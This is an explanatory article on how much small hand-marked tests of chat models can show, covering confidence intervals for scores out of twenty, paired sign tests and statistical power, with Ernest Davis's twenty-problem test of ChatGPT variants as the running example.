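# Comparing chat models on twenty hand-checked problems: what small samples can and cannot show

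## What is a small hand-checked comparison, and why run one?

In a small hand-checked comparison, a researcher gives the same ten to thirty problems or tasks, called items, to two or more chat models. Chat models are the language models behind products such as ChatGPT that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. The researcher marks the answers personally, rather than leaving this to a program or another language model, and reads each one closely enough to see how it went right or wrong. The result is usually a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, followed by some pages of comment on the answers that failed.

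### Benchmarks and casual impressions

Most published scores for chat models come from automatic benchmarks, which are large, fixed sets of questions graded by software. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists 5,000 questions for MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, and 2,500 for MGSM, a set of grade-school problems in many languages. Nobody reads every answer in tests that large. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, credits automatic grading with scale and consistency, but warns that automating a test leads testers towards whatever a machine can score, which may differ from what they wanted to know.

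*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks can overstate or understate how useful a model is in practice, because they favour short, cheap, precisely specified tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that these tests suit organisations short of time, expertise or money but cannot meet every purpose of evaluation.

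At the other extreme, someone tries a new model on a few tasks from their working day and forms an impression of it. Users call this "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and found that 82% had done it. It also found that 86% had come across a model that felt markedly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, so these impressions probably contain some real information.

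Two people can compare the same pair of models in good faith and reach opposite verdicts, because each chooses both the prompts and the standard of judgement. Itzhak and colleagues measured this effect by rewriting standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user and having a language model judge the answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, the preference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o reversed, with one model's share of wins rising from 9% on the original prompts to 94% on the personalised ones. Rewording the prompts without personalising them gave a share of 8%.

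In a small hand-checked comparison, the tester fixes the problems in advance, gives the same ones to every model, and reads the answers closely. Anyone who doubts the verdict can check the problems and the marks.

### Davis's twenty problems

A well-documented example is *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025). Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a self-described AI skeptic, tested three variants of ChatGPT from 18 to 21 June 2025. They were o3, which OpenAI had presented that April as its most powerful reasoning model, and the smaller o4-mini-high, with and without web search. Davis wrote all twenty problems, which covered plane and solid geometry, high school physics, calculus, number theory and real analysis.

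Davis had done this before. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and mathematics problems. Davis (2024) gave the same problems to the later o1-preview, which did much better but was still well short of perfect. Three of the twenty problems used in 2025 come from those earlier sets.

Davis had four aims in writing the problems:

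- A talented but not exceptional mathematics major should be able to solve them with reasonable effort, perhaps with a calculator or a symbolic algebra package.
- They should need only mathematics that students meet in high school or in the early weeks of basic college courses.
- They should be purely mathematical, with no call for physical constants or other outside knowledge.
- They should be somewhat "out of the box", unlike the exercises common in course materials, problem datasets and contests.

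Davis says the set only partly meets these aims. One geometry proof took Davis three hours to find. Part of a number theory problem depends on an 1837 theorem that many students will not know, and two of the problems meant to be unusual may be fairly standard. Davis kept the awkward problems in the set to see what the models would do with them.

| Variant | Points out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
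| o4-mini-high with web search | 16⅔ | about 83% (86% with partial credit) |
| o3 | 13⅔ to 15⅔ | 68% to 78% |
| o4-mini-high without web search | 13 | 65% |

The thirds in the scores come from an item with three parts. The ten-point range for o3 comes from two items for which a strict marker would give no credit and a lenient marker would give full credit. In one, o3 gave only half of a proof until Davis asked for the rest. In the other, it misread a slightly ambiguous question and answered correctly after Davis clarified the wording.

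Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student with suitable software would score 80–90%, but no student has taken the test. Davis's main conclusion was that the best variant had largely mastered mathematics at this level, in the sense that it would take a lot of work to collect many such problems that it gets wrong. Davis thought the sample was too small to tell with confidence whether web search had helped.

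These scores are for models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and scheduled o3's retirement for 26 August 2026. The test design is still useful, as is the full record of the problems and each variant's results.

### Why the tests stay small

Expert time is the most obvious limit on the number of problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that tests of specialised skill tend to have tens to hundreds of items, while older general benchmarks have up to thousands, because good labels are expensive. Their example is CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. A benchmark's builders produce its answer key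 once, but hand marking requires someone to read every new answer. Twenty problems and three models make sixty answers, and a fourth model adds twenty more. Nature reported that First Proof, a project that posed ten research problems to four AI systems in 2026, needed a jury of specialists in the relevant fields to mark the answers.

Good new problems are also scarce. They must be hard enough to separate the models and unlike anything in circulation, and the tester must know the right answers. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark for which more than 60 expert mathematicians produced around 300 problems. An author working alone will run out of ideas much sooner.

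Some answers are also hard for software to grade. A numerical result is simple to check, but a proof in ordinary prose has to be followed line by line, and advice or the readability of a program has no answer key. Testers usually have a second language model grade such answers against a rubric, a set of written marking rules. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to compare the model's grades with human ones on a representative sample, which still requires some marking by hand.

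Keeping a small set of questions private also reduces the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model has met a question in the public text it was trained on and may score higher than its ability warrants. NIST (2026) has opened a testing programme that holds its data in a sequestered environment for this reason. Web search creates a similar problem during testing. In *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, the evaluator complains that the strongest version of xAI's model often found published write-ups of problems it was supposed to solve unaided. An unpublished problem has no write-up to find. Seventeen of Davis's twenty problems were new in this sense in June 2025, but they stopped being private when Davis published them with solutions.

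Some people keep a personal test set to see how well models meet their own needs. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes nearly 100 tests that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini built from past conversations with chat models and calls "a benchmark for me". The tests cover what Carlini wants from a model: starting a programming project, modifying existing code, and finding facts that are hard to look up by keyword. Carlini asks each question without the elaborate instructions that can raise a score, and does not mind if a model has memorised the answer.

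The collection is larger than a typical hand-checked set, and code does most of the marking by running the programs the models write. But each cell of the results table links to the model's output, so a reader can see the answer behind each score. This matters because, in Carlini's results for six models of early 2025, the top four scored between 67% and 71% but failed on different problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (67% overall) failed both times it was asked to recognise text in an old encoding called uuencode, while GPT-4o (48% overall) succeeded all five times. Someone who often handles such files would learn more from that row than from the totals.

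### One result, four purposes

Suppose model A gets 17 of 20 problems right and model B gets 13. The conclusions the tester can draw depend on why they ran the comparison.

The tester may want to estimate A's success rate, or how often it solves problems of this kind. A statement about that rate is a rate claim, and it covers more than the twenty items. The items are a sample from the target population, which is the whole set of problems the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. Miller's analysis likewise treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

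A's 85% describes one run, in which A attempted each item once. As an estimate for the target population, it needs an interval, the range of true success rates compatible with the score. The Wilson method, one of those that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 95% for A and about 43% to 82% for B. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed an interval from each in this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

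All of this assumes that the items are a random sample from some larger set. Davis's are not. Davis calls them "neither a random nor a representative sample of any definable category" of mathematics problems. For a set like that, the interval doesn't include any error introduced by the choice of problems, and no formula can calculate that error.

Or the tester may only want to know which model is better. Comparing the two intervals, which overlap a good deal, ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. The tester can use that fact by making a paired comparison, going through the items one by one. Only split items, which one model gets right and the other wrong, help to separate the models. Scores of 17 and 13 could come from four split items, all in A's favour, or from ten, of which A wins seven and B three. The first pattern is better evidence for A, but the tester cannot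 tell from the totals which one occurred. Miller recommends pairing wherever practical, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing makes the comparison more precise without further testing.

A third reason for testing is to show that something can happen at all, and one sound case is enough for that. If one of A's 17 correct answers is a valid proof of a kind that no model had produced before, the other 19 marks don't affect that finding. The same is true of a fault, such as a single invented citation in one of B's answers. Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent one task, to develop and publish a simple iPhone application, and it succeeded with a single avoidable human intervention. This one trial shows that such a system could do the job, but not how often it would. A single case is only good evidence if it was marked correctly and the answer was not available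 to copy. The evidence that something never happens is much weaker, because twenty answers without an invented citation do not show that the model never invents one.

Finally, the tester may be looking for failure types, meaning named kinds of mistake such as a misread question or a missing case. For this purpose, B's seven wrong answers are more useful than A's 17 right ones. If four of the seven overlook negative numbers, the tester has found a weakness to probe with new problems, whichever model is ahead. (Two of Davis's three variants made this mistake on one problem.) Reading answers this way can also reveal strengths, and Epoch AI values it for catching signs of new abilities before they affect headline scores. But any estimate of how common a failure type is still has all the uncertainty of a small sample. A tester looking for mistakes will also want problems that the models are likely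 to get wrong, and a set chosen that way will understate their success rate on ordinary problems.

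## How much does a score out of twenty reveal about one model?

The interval of about 64% to 95% for model A's 17 right answers out of 20 assumes that the model answers each item once, that the marker scores every answer as right or wrong, and that the items are a random sample from the target population.

### How far chance moves the score

Let p be the model's success rate across the whole target population. Some items there will be easy for the model and others hopeless, but an item drawn at random has the same chance p of getting a right answer, whatever the mix. If the tester draws n items independently, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k right answers is

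P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items the model answers correctly. The average score is np. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from that average, is √(np(1 − p)).

A model that solves 70% of the population averages 14 on twenty items, with a standard deviation of about 2. It scores exactly 14 only 19% of the time. It scores 17 or more about one time in nine, and 11 or fewer about as often. Two careful testers who each drew twenty fresh items could therefore report 85% and 55% for the same model.

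Much of this spread comes from which problems the tester happens to draw. A tester who cares only about these twenty problems can ignore that part and consider only the variation between repeated runs. This is why NIST finds narrower intervals for accuracy on a fixed set of questions than for accuracy on the wider population of questions. It also finds that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

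### The usual formula and where it breaks

In practice the tester knows the score and wants to work back to p. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Writing p̂ for the observed proportion of right answers, and using it in place of the unknown p, gives the interval

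p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Miller recommends it for tests with a large number of questions. It also works tolerably for 10 right answers out of 20, where it gives 28% to 72%. For 17 out of 20 it gives 69% to 101%, which includes impossible values. For 20 out of 20 the term under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that twenty right answers prove the model never fails. For the same reason, a score of zero gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

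The formula fails because it estimates the spread from the score itself, and a score near 0 or 20 makes the spread look too small. A model with a true success rate of 95% gets all twenty items right 36% of the time, and each time the formula gives an interval that excludes the true rate. The scores whose intervals do include 95% have a total probability of only 64%. This total is the interval's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

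### Three intervals that suit twenty items

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by taking each possible true rate in turn and using the spread that belongs to that rate. It keeps every rate for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations. If the true rate were 64%, for example, the standard deviation of the proportion would be 10.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 21 points. A score of 85% is just within reach, so 64% is the lower limit for 17 out of 20. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

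centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The centre of the interval is the score the model would have had with nearly two more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones. For 17 out of 20, that is 79%. This shift towards 50% keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and stops it from shrinking to a point.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the bell curve. For a score of 17 out of 20, the lower limit is the true rate at which a score of 17 or more would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which a score of 17 or less would have that probability. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than they need to be.

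The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the true rate before seeing any answers. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For 17 out of 20 it is Beta(18, 4), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

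Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this interval, whereas the 95% in a Wilson interval describes how the method performs over many repeated tests. The Bayesian method can also be used to calculate the probability that the true rate is above a given value. With 17 right answers out of 20, the probability that it is above 70% is about 91%.

| Correct out of 20 | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
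|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28–72% | 30–70% | 27–73% | 30–70% |
| 13 | 44–86% | 43–82% | 41–85% | 43–82% |
| 17 | 69–101% | 64–95% | 62–97% | 64–95% |
| 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% | 84–100% |

It hardly matters which of the last three columns is used, since they differ by at most three points. All of them leave a great deal of uncertainty. At 13 out of 20, for example, the Wilson interval is 39 points wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many. A score of 68 out of 80, which is 85% like 17 out of 20, has a Wilson interval of 76% to 91%.

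Partial credit, such as the thirds in Davis's scores, does not fit the binomial distribution exactly. Miller notes that applying the formula for right-or-wrong answers to fractional scores tends to make the interval too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the simulation five times with different random numbers barely changed the results.

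The usual formula's intervals contained the true rate less often than stated, with the largest shortfall in the smallest tests. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also fell short. It draws new sets of answers, with replacement, from the model's own answers and uses the spread of their scores as the interval. If all twenty answers are right, every new set is also perfect, so the interval again has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

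They also found the failure in real results. In a test from the software company LangChain, a model has to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter. With only twenty questions, the usual formula gave some models intervals that extended below 0% or above 100% and gave others intervals of zero width. The same happened with the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

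Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found an even larger shortfall. In simulated tests of 15 items, 95% intervals from both the usual formula and the bootstrap contained the true rate only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper-Pearson. The gap is large partly because seven of the twelve true rates in the simulations were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the usual formula does worst. But when Arawjo drew 15 items at a time from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true rate, the usual formula's intervals still contained it only 85% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and the paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

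Wilson intervals can also contain the true rate less often than the intended 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target but falls to 89% at its lowest, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. With twenty items and the same true rate, coverage is about 92%. A tester who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% can use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are wider.

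The Bayesian interval depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation could not show how much a mismatched prior matters, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. They therefore ran further simulations in which the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while the method still assumed a uniform prior. The mismatch mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, and the problem shrank as the number of items grew. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual formula.

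They also explain why they avoid a more opinionated prior. Such a prior can narrow the interval, but it does so reliably only if the tester's beliefs are correct. A mistaken prior adds bias, which can be large with only twenty items. Suppose a tester is confident beforehand that the model's success rate is near 83% and expresses this as a Beta(100, 20) prior, which carries as much weight as 118 earlier results. If the model then gets only 10 of 20 right, the tester's estimate is still 79%, compared with 50% under a uniform prior.

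Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works when there are enough items. But it is hard to know in advance how many are enough, and the better methods are about as easy to use and no worse for large tests.

### When nothing goes wrong

A model can get a perfect score and still be unreliable. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of twenty successes in a row is (1 − f)^20, which equals 5% when f = 13.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model fails on less than about 14% of such items. This limit is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The two-sided Wilson interval in the table splits that risk between both ends, so it allows a failure rate of up to 16%.

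A shortcut for this calculation, known as the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n. It follows from taking logarithms of (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. For twenty items the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. The approximation is better with more than 30 items and poor with only a few. If five of the twenty items are about geometry and the model gets all five right, the rule gives a limit of 60% for its failure rate on geometry, while the exact limit is 45%.

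The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. Regulators now expect companies to use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not occur in their trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same applies to hand marking, because a marker who does not look up a model's references cannot report that it invented none.

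For many claims about safety, a limit of 14% is far too high. A model that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a certain kind of request has an 82% chance of answering twenty such requests without a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a rate of 1%, a million requests of that kind would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

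*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many prompts a model must handle without a failure to support a safety claim. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that, but a model that passed all 520 could still have a failure rate of about 0.57%.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%. It takes 138 clean answers to halve the odds in favour of the higher rate. By the same formula, twenty clean answers reduce those odds by only about 10%. Even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate were half that.

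Kaur points out that a small safety test can still be informative if it sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and a tester would need evidence for both success rates before relying on such a result. Twenty ordinary requests that the model handles without failure provide much weaker evidence of safety.

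### When twenty items count as fewer

All these calculations assume that the items are independent, meaning that once we know the model's overall success rate, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on another. This assumption often fails. If four questions concern the same text and the model misreads it, it may get all four wrong. The same can happen with the parts of a multi-part problem, or with several problems that depend on the same trick.

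The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Suppose the items come in equal groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the items in a group always succeed or fail together. Grouping multiplies the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard deviation, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

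n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a model's results on questions about the same text have a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions, four on each of five texts, carry as much information as eight independent questions. For a score of 85%, the Wilson formula with a sample size of eight gives a rough interval of 50% to 97%, compared with 64% to 95% for twenty independent questions. If the model always got the four questions on a text either all right or all wrong, the test would in effect have only five items.

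Miller measured this effect in large benchmarks by comparing the usual standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the average score, with one that allows for groups of related questions. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made up of the same 250 problems in ten languages. Dividing each test's number of questions by the square of its ratio gives effective sample sizes of about 1,030 for DROP and 710 for MGSM. The effect varies a good deal between tests. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

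Miller's correction is less reliable in a small test, because a handful of groups gives a poor estimate of how strongly the items within each group are related. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, intervals based on the correction still contained the true success rate too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian method did well at every sample size. It gives each group its own success rate, which varies around the model's overall rate.

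A simpler precaution is to score each group of related questions as one item, as Davis did with the three-part problem. This leaves fewer items and a wider interval, but it avoids counting the same misunderstanding several times. A tester who can write only twenty questions will usually learn more about a model's overall success rate by asking one question on each of twenty texts than four on each of five texts.

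## Can twenty problems show that one model is better than another?

Model A got 17 of the twenty problems right, and model B got 13. To judge whether luck could explain A's lead, the tester has to count the problems that only one of the two models got right.

### The sign test

An item that both models solve, or both fail, does not favour either model. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats the number of items that only one model solves as the effective sample size of a paired comparison. In one of its comparisons, there were 35 such questions out of 200, with one method solving 18 of them and the other solving 17.

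Suppose the two models are equally good, meaning that on any given item both have the same chance p of answering correctly. If they answer independently, the probability that only A is right is p(1 − p), and the probability that only B is right is (1 − p)p. These are equal for any p, so a split item is as likely to go to A as to B, whether it is easy or hard.

If six items split and the models are equally good, the probability that all six go to A is (1/2)^6, or 1/64. All six going to B would be just as lopsided, so we double this to get 1/32, or 0.031. This is the p-value, the probability that equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If only five items split and all five go to the same model, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is slightly too high to be significant.

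When the weaker model wins some of the split items, we also have to count the other results that are at least as lopsided. Nine tosses can come out in 2^9 = 512 ways. In one of them B wins nothing, and in nine B wins exactly once. The p-value for eight to one is therefore 2 × 10/512 = 0.039. For seven to one it is 2 × 9/256 = 0.070. In general, if m items split and the weaker model wins w of them,

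p-value = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, w)] / 2^m

with a value of 1 if the two models win equally often. This is the sign test, also known as the exact form of McNemar's test after Quinn McNemar, who introduced the test in 1947. It is still in everyday use: *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies it to 40 paired comparisons.

| Split items won by the weaker model | Wins the stronger model needs | p-value | p-value with one win fewer |
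|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

On a test of twenty problems, one model must lead by at least six, or 30 percentage points, for the difference to be significant. A score of 17 to 13 is therefore never significant. If the higher-scoring model solved four problems that the other missed, and the other solved none that it missed, the p-value is 0.125. If those counts are seven and three, the p-value is 0.34.

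Problems on which the models agree affect the gap between their scores but not the p-value. If one model solves six problems that the other misses, and misses none that the other solves, it leads by 30 percentage points on a twenty-problem test but by 3 on a 200-problem test.

The sign test raises false alarms less often than its 5% threshold allows, because its p-values move in jumps. With six split items, one model must win all six for the result to be significant, which happens 3% of the time when the models are equally good. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates the test's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. In samples of 10 to 30 pairs, the rate averaged 0.9% and never exceeded 2.8%. A test this strict also makes real differences harder to detect.

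Fagerland and colleagues recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Their example is a study of 21 children before and after stem cell transplants, in which seven children developed a sign of lung trouble and one lost it. The sign test gives 0.070 for this seven-to-one split, and the mid-p test gives 0.039. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, but it did so in every scenario they tried. Under this test, a five-to-none split is also significant, at 0.031, but a four-to-none split is not, at 0.0625. Because the choice of test can change the conclusion, the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

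### Comparing the three ChatGPT variants

Davis's published table gives a result for each variant on each problem. Grouping the problems by pattern makes the split items easy to see.

| Problems | o3 | o4-mini-high, no search | o4-mini-high, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4–7, 12, 14, 16, 17, 20 | Right | Right | Right |
| 3, 15, 19 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8, 9, 13 | Right | Wrong | Right |
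| 10 | Two parts of three | Right | Two parts of three |
| 11 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 18 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The two versions of o4-mini-high score the same on fifteen problems. The version with search does better on problems 8, 9, 13 and 18 and worse on problem 10. The split is four to none (p = 0.125) if we set problem 10 aside, and four to one (p = 0.375) if we count it as a loss for search. The gap between 16⅔ and 13 is therefore weak evidence that search helps.

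The evidence that the version with search is better than o3 is weaker still. It beats o3 on problems 11 and 18 and loses on none, which gives a p-value of 0.5. This result also depends on the marking. In the table, o3 gets credit for problem 17, which it misread, but not for problem 15, where it left the proof half finished. A stricter marker who failed o3 on problem 17 would make the split three to none, with a p-value of 0.25. A more lenient marker who passed o3 on both problems would make it two to one, with a p-value of 1.

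All four problems that favour search are about geometry, so they may not be four independent pieces of evidence. The model without search made a different mistake in each. It missed most of the odd cases in problem 8, wrongly put the centre of a region at the origin in problem 9, went wrong in the algebra in problem 13, and overlooked a connecting strip in problem 18. But if it was weak at geometry in general, the result depends heavily on how many geometry problems the set happened to contain.

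Differences between subjects can matter even in very large tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined ten leading models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two models adjacent in the ranking were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions could detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

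Davis could not see why web search would help with these four problems. The only answer that showed signs of using the web cited seven unhelpful references and was wrong. Davis attributed the reverse result on problem 10 to random variation between answers, which could also explain some of the other four results.

In a footnote, Davis also made a rough significance calculation. It counts the parts of problems 10 and 20 separately, which makes 24 items, and assumes that both variants answer every item correctly with the same probability q. Davis then calculated the probability that one variant would get four more items right than the other while missing at most one item that the other got right. This probability is highest, at about 0.05, when q is 0.85.

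We can check this figure. With q at 0.85, only the first variant gets a given item right with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, only the second does with the same probability, and they tie with probability 0.745. Adding the probabilities of all results with a lead of at least four and at most one loss gives 0.0496.

However, when we count by parts, the variant with search got 20 items right and the other got 17, a lead of three rather than four. The same calculation for a lead of at least three gives a maximum of about 0.09. That figure covers only results that favour search. Doubling it to allow for the opposite result, as the sign test does, gives about 0.19.

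The assumption that all items are equally difficult doesn't fit the results either. If q were 0.85 for every item, both variants would fail a given item 2.25% of the time, so a shared failure would occur about once in every two such tests. They failed three items together, which would happen in fewer than 2% of tests. The sign test does not need this assumption, because the difficulty of each item cancels out.

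Davis called the calculation "really not a kosher way to do statistics" and doubted whether a proper way existed for problems chosen so unsystematically. The sign test avoids part of this difficulty. If two models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves a split item, however the tester chose it, so the test can be applied to any set of problems. But a significant result would show only that the models differ on these twenty problems. Extending the conclusion to other problems would still require a representative sample.

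### How large a gap can twenty items detect?

A non-significant result could mean that the models are equally good or that the test was too small. To judge which is more likely, we need the test's power, the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists.

Suppose that, in the target population, A alone solves 25% of items and B alone solves 5%. The true gap is 20 percentage points, and exactly one model solves 30% of items. In a test of twenty items, we would expect about six such splits, five for A and one for B. A five-to-one split has a p-value of 0.22, so a typical result would not be statistically significant.

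To calculate the power, we add up the probabilities of all the results that would be significant. The probability that A alone solves a items and B alone solves b is

20! / (a! × b! × (20 − a − b)!) × 0.25^a × 0.05^b × 0.70^(20 − a − b)

- With no wins for B, A needs at least six. The total probability of these results is 15.6%.
- With one win for B, A needs at least eight, which adds 3.8%.
- With two or more wins for B, the significant results add less than 0.2%.

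With twenty items, the sign test therefore has only a 19.6% chance (its power) of detecting this 20-point gap. The mid-p test would raise the power to about 31%. Even if A solved every item on which the models split, which is 30% of all items, the sign test would detect the difference only 58% of the time.

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. To find how many items this takes, we can score each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if the models agree. Let d be the true gap in accuracy and s the proportion of items that only one model gets right, both as fractions. A's lead over N items averages Nd. Its standard deviation is √(Ns) if the models are equally good and √(N(s − d²)) if the gap is d.

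If we treat the lead as following a bell curve, it is significant when it exceeds 1.96√(Ns). For this to happen 80% of the time, the average lead must be above that threshold by 0.84 standard deviations:

Nd = 1.96√(Ns) + 0.84√(N(s − d²))

Dividing by √N and rearranging gives

N = [(1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)) / d]²

With s at 0.30, the calculation goes as follows.

| True gap | 1.96√s | 0.84√(s − d²) | Sum divided by d | Items needed |
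|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.074 | 0.428 | 7.51 | about 56 |
| 10 points | 1.074 | 0.452 | 15.26 | about 230 |
| 5 points | 1.074 | 0.458 | 30.63 | about 940 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items. Kotawala uses a slightly simpler formula, with s − d² in both places, which gives 51, 228 and 934. The sign test needs more items than either formula gives, because it is conservative. Fagerland and colleagues found that, in a set of scenarios with a 25-point gap, reaching 80% power took an average of 49 pairs with the sign test and 43 with the mid-p test.

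These numbers would be even larger without pairing. In 40 comparisons among five small open models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala also warns that taking the result of an unpaired power calculator and then adjusting it for pairing gives only half the number of questions needed with several popular calculators.

The formula can also show that a test is too small to detect any possible gap reliably. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. If two systems split on 25% of them, the gap between their scores would have to be 34 points for the test to have 80% power at a stricter 1% significance level. But the gap can't exceed 25 points, because only the items on which the systems split contribute to it. *PolyRoute* does not rank systems within a single language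 because it lacks the resolution to do so.

### A 92% chance and a non-significant test

Bayesian methods give the probability that A is better than B, which may be all that someone choosing between them wants to know. With uniform priors, A's success rate follows the Beta(18, 4) distribution, as before, and B's follows Beta(14, 8). Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of rates from the two distributions and counting how often A's is higher. For these scores, A's rate is higher in about 92% of pairs.

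This figure ignores pairing. To account for it, we can put a uniform prior on the share of split items that A would win in the long run. If A wins four split items and loses none, the probability that this share is above one half is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%. If A wins seven and loses three, it is 89%.

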